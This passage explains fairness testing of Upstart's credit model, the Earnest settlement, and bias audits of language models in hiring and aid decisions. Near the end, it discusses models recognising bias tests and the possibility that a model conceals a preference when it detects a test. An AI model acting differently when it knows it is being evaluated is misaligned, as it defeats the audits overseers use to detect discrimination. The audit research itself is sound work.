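In December 2020 Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and the advocacy group appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Their agreement let the firm choose its tests after consulting them (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Relman Colfax issued four reports under the same title, in April and November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. It tested the model only after Upstart had changed it, so the tests cannot show whether the changes helped.

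US credit law generally forbids lenders to use race or sex as an input, and the ban extends to close proxies. Agencies and courts have not clearly defined "close proxy", but it usually means a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected attribute. The college an applicant attended can be strongly correlated with race without being a close proxy, provided it also helps predict repayment among people of the same race. An applicant's preferred language is more likely to be one, because it is closely tied to national origin and probably has little other connection with repayment. Using a close proxy is disparate treatment, which a lender usually cannot defend by showing a business need.

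The monitor's test had two stages:

1. Train simple models to predict people's group from Upstart's inputs, and compare the results with guesses based only on the groups' sizes.
2. If some inputs predict the group well, train Upstart's model on members of one group alone, with and without those inputs.

The second stage works because an input cannot improve predictions by revealing group membership when everyone belongs to the same group. If it still improves them, it must carry other useful information.

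The table gives the first-stage results as F1 scores, which combine the share of people the model assigns to a group who belong to it with the share of the group's members the model identifies. A perfect score is 1. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| Attribute | Guessing | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
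| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax considered the improvement for race too small to matter and found that no single input stood out, so it did not go on to the second stage. It later reached the same conclusion for sex. Several inputs predicted age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree. But they also improved predictions within a single age group, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not close proxies. As a precaution, it recommended that Upstart treat all graduation dates before a cutoff the same, and Upstart agreed.

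These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The race labels were estimated from surnames and addresses, and errors in the labels make race harder to predict. The monitor was more concerned about interactions, which are combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. Suppose half of each group rents a home and half has been in the same job for five years. In group A, 90% of people fit both descriptions or neither, while in group B only 10% do. Neither fact alone helps predict a person's group, but guessing A for people who fit both or neither, and B for everyone else, is right 90% of the time.

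A random forest can also combine inputs, so its low score for race is some evidence against a strong hidden proxy. But it may not combine them in the same way as Upstart's model, and the monitor could not examine the combinations that Upstart's model forms. The monitor therefore said it could not rule out proxies, and suggested that Upstart weigh the benefits of its complex model against those of one that is easier to interpret.

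### The gap in approvals

A model without close proxies can still have a disparate impact. Upstart's model estimates an applicant's risk, a second program turns that risk into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects anyone whose rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A gap in estimated risk between groups can lead to more rejections where lenders set a low maximum, and to higher interest rates where they set a high one.

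In early 2021, the impact ratio for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white applicants was below 0.90, but the public reports omit the exact figure. The monitor weighted each person by the estimated probability of belonging to each race. This method understated the gaps in the mortgage data discussed earlier, so the true ratio may have been lower. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Interest rates were somewhat higher for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, though not by enough to cross the monitor's threshold. In their joint announcement, issued by Upstart (2024), the parties simplified this to a finding of no pricing disparities.

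The monitor chose a threshold of 0.90 instead of four-fifths because developers can adjust and retest a credit model far more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. It did not adjust for creditworthiness, since that would assume that the usual measures have no fairer substitute. Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide challenge caused by decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor agreed that such gaps are common in credit models and do not by themselves prove a violation. Its next task was to look for a less discriminatory alternative under the three-step disparate impact test, which it applied to credit as the law stood before a 2026 federal rule.

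### The search for a fairer model

Relman Colfax described the search in its third report:

1. Use an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns, and retrain it.
3. Calculate each new model's prediction error and impact ratios.
4. Reject any model that creates a serious new disparity for another group or worsens an existing one.
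5. Put the most promising models through Upstart's pricing and approval steps.

Most candidate models were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model, using Upstart's error measure, which covers both defaults and early repayment.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
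| Increase in accepted loans | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Fall in lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% | 12.2% |

Both models raised the impact ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor then had to decide how much additional error was acceptable.

The monitor based its method on the uncertainty in the existing model's error. Upstart tests a model by dividing past borrowers into equal parts, training on all but one and testing on the one left out, until it has tested on every part. With five parts, the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so if Upstart repeated the exercise on different borrowers, the average would have about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original figure. The monitor proposed accepting any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Model 2 qualified, but Model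 4 did not. Upstart had already replaced the existing model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the method for future versions.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart rejected the monitor's range. It compares two models on the same borrowers to see whether one is reliably more accurate. Suppose a model's errors in five tests are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, for an average of 500 and a standard error of about 7. An alternative model's error is five points higher in every test, so its average is 505. Under the monitor's method, the alternative is acceptable because its average is within the range, but under Upstart's it is clearly worse because its error was higher in all five tests.

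Upstart's method is better for finding out whether two models differ, because an unusually difficult set of borrowers affects both. Upstart also had a business reason to care about small differences, since the banks and investors that fund its loans may take their money elsewhere if returns disappoint. Luck may even out over many loans, but a consistently less accurate model keeps losing money. The monitor's range also depends on how Upstart runs the test. With 15 parts instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely qualify. The monitor thought this narrower range overstated the test's precision, but it is still odd for a lender's legal duty to depend on the number of parts.

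The monitor argued that a real difference in model performance may not matter to the business. Under federal guidance on credit discrimination, the test is whether a fairer method can "reasonably" achieve the lender's purpose just as well, and Upstart was already using a model whose error could easily be 10 points higher than expected. Some lenders accept a 5% decline in performance before they rebuild a model, and a court might ask why they would not accept a similar decline to reduce a disparity.

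To see whether small differences last, the monitor trained two models on borrowers from before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other borrowers from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of those later loans. This supports the monitor's argument but doesn't settle it, because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and chose which variables to drop partly by using data that included the later loans.

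Model 2 also predicted defaults as well as the existing model did, so there was little sign that it would lend to more people who couldn't repay. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit is doubtful because it assumes the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so any departure from them appears to reduce profit. In a check on earlier borrowers, the existing model and both alternatives predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 came closest to the actual number.

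In its final report, Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned that a lender might never adopt an alternative model, even after a diligent search, if it considers only those that exactly match the original's performance. Developers tune the original to score as well as possible on a chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. Setting a limit in advance, such as a maximum loss of profit, would avoid this problem without tying the limit to the number of tests.

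Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.90. Citing costs, it planned to use its newer search technique only when the ratio falls below 0.80. Upstart says its stricter accuracy standard can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor has not verified this claim. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved.

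### Why equally accurate models can differ

The search rests on the idea that a lender can often choose among models that are about equally accurate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. Two models each approve 100 people:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in group A | 60, of whom 45 repay | 52, of whom 39 repay |
| Approvals in group B | 40, of whom 30 repay | 48, of whom 36 repay |
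| Total errors | 50 | 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Each model approves 75 people who repay and 25 who don't, and rejects 25 who would have repaid. The lender does equally well with either, but group B does much better with model Q. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how many people a model misjudges.

Several models can be nearly tied for accuracy, and which one the developers end up with may depend on chance or on minor choices, such as which of two similar variables to keep. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this model multiplicity in a 2022 paper, and argued that it weakens a firm's excuse for using a model with a larger disparity. Upstart's inputs overlapped so heavily that when the monitor converted them into separate components, it could discard 54% of the components and still keep more than 95% of the variation in the data. But even when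 many models are possible, there may be none that is both fairer and exactly as accurate, and Model 2 was slightly less accurate by Upstart's measure.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas set out limits on the search for fairer models. Once everyone's outcome is known, it is almost always possible to construct a fairer rule for those particular people, but it may not work on the next applicants. Another limit is that equal approval rates require some errors when groups would repay at different rates. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a model that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.67. Finding the fairest model at a given level of performance is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. They nevertheless found that searches that take little computation often turn up improvements, so the difficulty of finding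 the best model doesn't excuse a firm from looking for a better one.

Proving that no fairer model exists is harder than finding one. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method that either produces a less discriminatory model or certifies that none exists within set limits on errors. The certificate covers only linear models built from particular data and variables, so it could not establish that a complex model like Upstart's has no fairer alternative.

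Upstart gave the monitor access to its data and model, so the monitor could search for an alternative. A rejected applicant who sued would normally have to produce an alternative without that access.

### The settlement with Earnest

Until September 2017, the student loan company Earnest included the cohort default rate of an applicant's college in its refinancing model. This government figure measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. An applicant with a good record could therefore lose points because of other people's defaults. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, barred the lender Sallie Mae from using the rate after finding that this violated credit discrimination law.

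In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the student loan lender Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest's use of the loan default rate at applicants' schools made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, does not give the size of the disparity. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting a violation, so no court ruled on them.

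The office also alleged that staff had to choose reasons for a rejection from a menu that, at various times, left out some of the education variables. An applicant whose college had counted against her might have received a different explanation. As in the St George's case, the office alleged that Earnest had designed a later model at least partly to copy earlier decisions, in this case decisions from its refinancing business, which the office considered arbitrary and unfair.

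Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings as inputs. It must also test its models for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update, and keep records of each model's data, settings and test results. The settlement sets no maximum disparity and does not specify how Earnest should choose between a more accurate model and a fairer one, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

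### Credit for people with short histories

One argument for using education data is that it can help people who have never borrowed. Lenders rely heavily on past borrowing, so these applicants, particularly young people and recent immigrants, struggle to get a first loan and build a credit record. A degree or current enrollment gives lenders something else to consider, and Upstart let applicants without a credit score qualify on that basis. Traditional credit scores also put Black and Hispanic borrowers disproportionately in the lowest bands, so removing education data would not make lending decisions neutral.

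Upstart reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged approved borrowers 16% lower interest rates. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group Upstart tested. The model approved people with credit scores from 620 to 660, just below the range lenders prefer, about twice as often. The bureau published these results in 2019 but did not replicate them. It had given Upstart a letter in 2017 saying it had no plans to take action over the model. In its *No-Action Letter Application* (2020), Upstart offered additional discrimination testing in return for a new letter.

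Even if the figures are right, they do not isolate the effect of education. They compare Upstart's whole system with a traditional model that Upstart built, so some or all of the improvement may have come from other variables or from machine learning. Wider access can still leave a disparity in place. If a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and both rates rise by 27%, the new rates are 63.5% and 38.1%. More Black applicants get loans, but the impact ratio is still 0.60 and the gap has grown from 20 points to about 25.

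The benefit also depends on which education data a lender uses. Some data describe the applicant, such as her degree, and some describe other people, such as the average income or default rate at her college. An applicant without a credit record has little else in her file to outweigh a college average, so the people education data could help most are also most at risk if their college's figure is misleading. A test could measure how much of the benefit requires knowing which college applicants attended, by training the model with and without each kind of data and comparing approvals among people with short credit histories. The monitor did not publish such a comparison.

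## First name-based audits of language models, 2023 and 2024

A lender such as Upstart chooses its credit model's inputs and trains the model on past loans. An employer can have a language model judge job applications without doing either, because the model has already been trained on large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. The employer can describe the job, paste in a résumé and ask for a rating. The résumé includes the applicant's name, which can change the rating even though nobody wrote a rule about names or supplied any past hiring decisions.

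Researchers began to measure this effect in 2023. Their early results describe the models of that time, which newer ones have since replaced.

### How a model comes to treat names differently

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. If a name often appears near words about nursing or crime, the model predicts better by learning that association. The Word Embedding Association Test, which *Bias in AI systems* describes, measures such associations in the numbers that represent words inside a model. It can show, for example, whether men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words.

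Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from insulting or stereotyping groups. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, suggest two ways this stage could also tilt decisions in a group's favour. The raters' preferences may differ from those of the typical American voter, or the model may overgeneralise from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. Tamkin and colleagues call these explanations speculation, since separating the causes would mean training large models repeatedly, which would be very expensive.

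### Turning an answer into a callback, a score or a rank

A language model does not phone applicants, so auditors need a substitute for the callback. The early studies used three:

- The probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether to hire someone or approve a request.
- A numerical rating, which becomes a callback if it reaches a cutoff.
- A rank, with the applicants at the top counted as selected.

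The size of the gap depends on whether an audit compares the model's probabilities or its final answers. Suppose a model gives a 62% probability of "yes" under one name and 58% under another. If the software always returns the likelier answer, both applicants get a yes and the gap disappears. If the probabilities are 52% and 48%, one applicant gets a yes and the other a no, though the difference is still four points.

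Auditors can submit the same résumé under two names, as Collier did at St George's, so that only the name differs. But a model can answer the same question differently each time. In one of the studies below, chance alone moved an application's rating by about half a point on a five-point scale, so detecting a small effect required many applications.

### Loans, visas and job offers

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's own Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions, including mortgages, visas, parole and organ transplants. Only two concerned job offers. "Yes" always favored the person described. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 questions.

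They converted each probability of "yes", *p*, into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compared each group with white men aged 60. A difference of +1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Log odds kept effects visible in decisions where nearly everyone got a yes.

When the question stated race and gender outright, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. When a name replaced the stated race and gender, the racial advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction; emotional wording, for instance, made them larger.

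The study covers an unusually wide range of decisions, but each question described an imaginary person in a paragraph rather than providing a full application. It also did not test combinations of race and gender, so it could have missed a penalty that applied only to Black men.

### Ratings of job applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used résumés and transcribed video interviews from 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and titles. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, picked at random, which removed clues such as attendance at a historically Black college.

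Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral summarised each application and rated it from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern persisted in a further test on GPT-3.5 that replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

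The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports a slight preference in the same direction. Its *Supplemental Material* covers 11 models and reports resulting differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points, largest at the strictest cutoffs.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern by race. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing education, experience and skills at random from real-world distributions. They gave each résumé a name that suggested a sex and a race, and had GPT-3.5 score the résumé from 0 to 100. The table compares each group's scores with those of white men who had similar qualifications.

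| | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

If employers called back everyone who scored at least 80, white men would be called back 1.4 percentage points more often than Black men, and Black women about 0.3 points more often than white women. Because the penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out, an audit of race alone would have shown Black applicants scoring only 0.07 points below white applicants on average.

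The effects are small. About 35% of all résumés scored at least 80. If the four groups were equally large, the impact ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold. The model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.30 could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing.

The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, and put the differences in hiring chances at about one to three percentage points. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models scored women higher. They write in one place that most of the models scored Black men lower, but in another that all five did.

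### Ranking résumés with embedding models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a different kind of software. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers instead of writing an answer. Its developers train it so that texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it, get lists that point in similar directions. If **r** is the list for a résumé and **d** the list for a job description, their cosine similarity is

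cos(**r**, **d**) = (**r** · **d**) / (|**r**| |**d**|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Real lists have far more than the two numbers used in this example. If a job description becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a résumé becomes (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.96. If a different name turns the same résumé into (0.5, 0.87), the similarity falls to 0.92. An employer who shortlists everyone above 0.94 would then select the applicant under the first name but not the second.

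Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 real résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. Three embedding models ranked the résumés, and the top 10% counted as selected. That gave 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White-associated names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests for race, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Among men only, white-associated names were selected more often in all 27 tests.

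The study's findings on sex are harder to interpret. The models favored men's names in 51.9% of the tests that combined both races and women's names in 11.1%. But when the applicants were of the same race, the models favored women's names more often than men's, among both white and Black applicants.

The percentages measure the share of tests that favored each group, not the size of the difference. With at least 160 résumés selected for each job description, even a modest difference in selection rates can be statistically significant, so the 85.1% figure cannot be compared with a callback gap of two or three percentage points. The race percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 27, so they may combine more tests than the paper states.

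The racial result also depended on how common the names were. To imitate the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they instead used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original preference for white names may therefore have been a preference for familiar names. This makes it doubtful that the models had learned a general preference for white people, but real applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, and distinctively Black names tend to be rarer.

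In a later article, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan suggest that tests of openly available models can approximate the effects of commercial hiring systems. That is plausible for products that rank résumés by similarity, but less so for those that use a model to rate applicants. An embedding model compares texts without judging whether someone deserves the job, and training it to match texts gives its developers no occasion to correct unfair judgments of that kind.

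All three embedding models descend from Mistral 7B, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Gaebler and colleagues tested a version of Mistral 7B that answers questions and found no comparable preference for white applicants. An employer might use both kinds of model, one to shortlist 100 of 1,000 applicants and the other to rate those 100. An audit of only the second model would miss the people whom the first had excluded.

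### Dialect as a proxy for race

An applicant's own words can also suggest race, and changing the name does not alter them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. For example, "I be so happy" can describe something that happens regularly. They gave models tweets in this dialect or in standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. Some tweets were paired so that the meaning was the same and only the dialect differed.

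They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The researchers also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was the defendant's tweet, and recorded which outcome each model considered more probable:

| | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
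| Death sentence instead of life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

No court would decide a case on a tweet, so these figures measure an association, not a likely rate of wrongful convictions.

The same models could describe Black people favorably when asked about them directly. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* lists "brilliant" and "ambitious" as typical answers about Black people, and "suspicious" and "aggressive" as typical answers about speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the words describing Black people improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while those describing speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

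Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers know about openly racist text and remove or discourage it, but common sets of human ratings contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. Experiments with Appalachian English and with text containing errors indicated that a general dislike of non-standard English does not adequately explain the result. A greater limitation is that only two of the 12 model versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been trained on human ratings.

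The effect has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 short introductions, each written in both dialects. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the introduction was in African American English. The same models slightly favoured Black names. Törnberg created the dialect versions by systematically applying a list of features. Hofmann and colleagues found that models stereotype more strongly when dialect features are more frequent, so a real applicant who uses only a few of them would probably face a smaller penalty.

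Dialect matters less for résumés, which people usually write in standard English, than for interview transcripts and social media posts. An employer filling a writing job could argue that standard English is a legitimate requirement, but that would not justify inferring from dialect that a speaker is lazy or aggressive.

### Why the early results were hard to compare

The direction of bias already differed between the first studies:

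| | Models | Material | Measure | Black compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Paragraphs about imaginary people | Log odds of "yes" | Higher, but not clearly so with names | Higher |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Real résumés and job descriptions | Place in the top 10% | Lower in most tests | Mixed |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Eight models, later 11 | Real teaching applications | Rating from 1 to 5 | Generally higher | Higher |
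| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later five models | Artificial entry-level résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Men lower, women higher | Higher |
| Hofmann and colleagues | 12 versions of five models | Tweets in two dialects | Probability of a word | Lower for dialect speakers | Not tested |

Gaebler and colleagues and An and colleagues both tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model cannot fully explain why their results differ. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Gaebler and colleagues report the effect of race averaged over men and women, which could hide a penalty for Black men. The studies also used different jobs, names and amounts of information about each applicant.

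Studies disagreed even when they used the same version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of résumé screening with one version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. Researchers would have had to run the same résumés and names through every model, and measure the answers the same way, to find out whether the models or the methods caused such disagreements.

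## Why audits of newer language models disagree

Gao and colleagues ran the same job applications through 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, and measured every answer the same way. They modelled their audit on Kline and colleagues' field experiment at 108 large American firms. For each of about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements, they made four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model received one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

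The oldest model, GPT-3.5, had a callback gap of +2.12 points, very close to the 2.1 points in the field experiment. All 13 later models had gaps below zero, meaning more callbacks for Black names. Seven of these gaps were clearly too large to be chance, and the other six were borderline or indistinguishable from zero. The table shows nine of the 14 models. An asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain, after adjusting for the number of models tested.

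| Model | Release | Gap by race (white minus Black) | Gap by sex (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
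| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |

The reversal also appears for sex. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured men.

### Counting the pairs that split

GPT-3.5 gave both profiles the same answer in 94% of pairs. It approved only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is the gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different answers, gives (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. If names made no difference, this value would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. Because the four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the margins of error by resampling whole advertisements, and the gap remained statistically significant.

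A model can treat two groups alike on average and still answer differently for the two names in many pairs. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, split 2,803 pairs (12%), twice as many as GPT-3.5. But 1,382 went one way and 1,421 the other, so its gap was only −0.16 points. Some of those splits may be random, and submitting each profile twice under the same name would show how many.

The size of a gap also has to be judged against the model's overall approval rate. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio by race was about 0.98, although it rejected roughly 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names. Claude 3 Haiku approved only 25%. Its gap of −5.80 points means that it approved about 22% of men and 28% of women. The resulting ratio of 0.79 is the only one in the audit below the four-fifths threshold.

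### Later training as an explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced the preference for white names in the text it learned from, that developers' later training then pushed models too far the other way, and that newer methods are bringing them back towards neutral. This is a hypothesis, because they did not test any model before and after that later training and had only one model from 2023.

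Gao and colleagues' own figures suggest that release date doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that the same company released four months later, had almost none. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 also weakens the case for a clean break between generations. Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, favoured women and non-white groups when the question stated sex and race, and two audits from that period found that GPT-3.5 itself rated women higher than men. Gao and colleagues have established the narrower point that GPT-3.5 favoured white and male names when asked for a yes or no about a phone screen, and that the later models they tested did not.

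### Rating people singly or ranking them together

Audits may also disagree because they test different kinds of judgment. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for charitable aid with rent, medical bills or education. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

When rating single requests, the models gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When ranking, the same models put Asian claimants 0.067 places behind white ones, which amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings. They ranked Black and white claimants equally and put Hispanic claimants slightly behind, though chance could explain that gap. These effects are small, but their direction changed with the task.

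The models divided money more equally when the comparison was obvious. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, equal splits became rare, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate the disparities models would produce in use.

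The comparison of $36 with $121 probably overstates the point, because both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. A model that divides money unevenly for reasons unrelated to names will show some gap by chance, and averaging sizes keeps chance gaps in opposite directions from canceling out. Splitting the money equally prevents these chance gaps. The claimants' stories also mattered far more than their names. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

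### What a finding of no difference can rule out

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro). In each field they put 40 names on 12 profiles and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

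The 36 planned contrasts each compared one group with white applicants, or women with men, in one field and one type of task. If names never mattered, testing each contrast at the usual 5% level would still produce about two false alarms. After a correction for this, none of the 36 remained significant, and the reversal did not appear.

A study can also find no disparity because it is too imprecise to detect one. As one check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error that included zero. The method is therefore reliable for large disparities but not for the small ones in dispute.

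The second check, an equivalence test, gives stronger evidence. It requires researchers to name in advance the smallest effect they want to rule out, and then to show that their whole margin of error lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects:

- For hiring rankings, the limit was 0.067 places, and the data excluded any penalty for Black names above 0.052.
- For hiring ratings, the limit was 0.090 points, and the data excluded any advantage for Black names above 0.084.

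The first result required 600 extra sets of four applications, which were added after the original 150 proved too few. In lending and triage, the rankings were still too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

Names may still have had an effect, even though none of the 36 results survived the correction. Black names received 0.047 points more than white ones in hiring and 0.045 more in lending, and neither margin of error included zero before the correction. These differences would fit a small, fairly consistent advantage for Black names, about half the size Lukk reported. In an exploratory test of two models, the advantage nearly vanished when the models reasoned before answering.

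*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) also found very little racial or gender bias in three current models, even with weaker candidates, looser instructions and language about cultural fit. The study included a check that the models respond to real differences in candidates' quality. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés.

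### Ties and models that recognise the test

When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, they always gave all four the same rank. They also gave equal ranks whenever the names came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties are therefore little evidence of how the models treat race, or that a model spotted a test of racial bias and concealed a preference. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and a tie is a sensible answer to four applications with the same qualifications.

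The models did recognise the tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked its purpose. In their own words, the models described 89% of the sets that differed only by racial group as tests of fairness or bias, and the same share of the sets that differed only by hobby or neighbourhood. The figure was 2% for sets in which race varied along with the quality of the applications.

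The wording of this question mattered too. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the sets that mixed race with quality. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which race didn't vary, so the option seems to have prompted the answer. Researchers who use multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how often models recognise a test.

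Recognition and identical applications always occurred together, so the study can't separate their effects. Lukk has the same problem with the equal division of money. The models may have detected a test, learned from similar examples in training, or rightly treated equal need equally.

Allowing ties also limits what Vohra and Ravikiran can say about Lukk's reversal, because part of the reversal may depend on forcing a model to rank equal candidates. When they ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

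### The effect of list order

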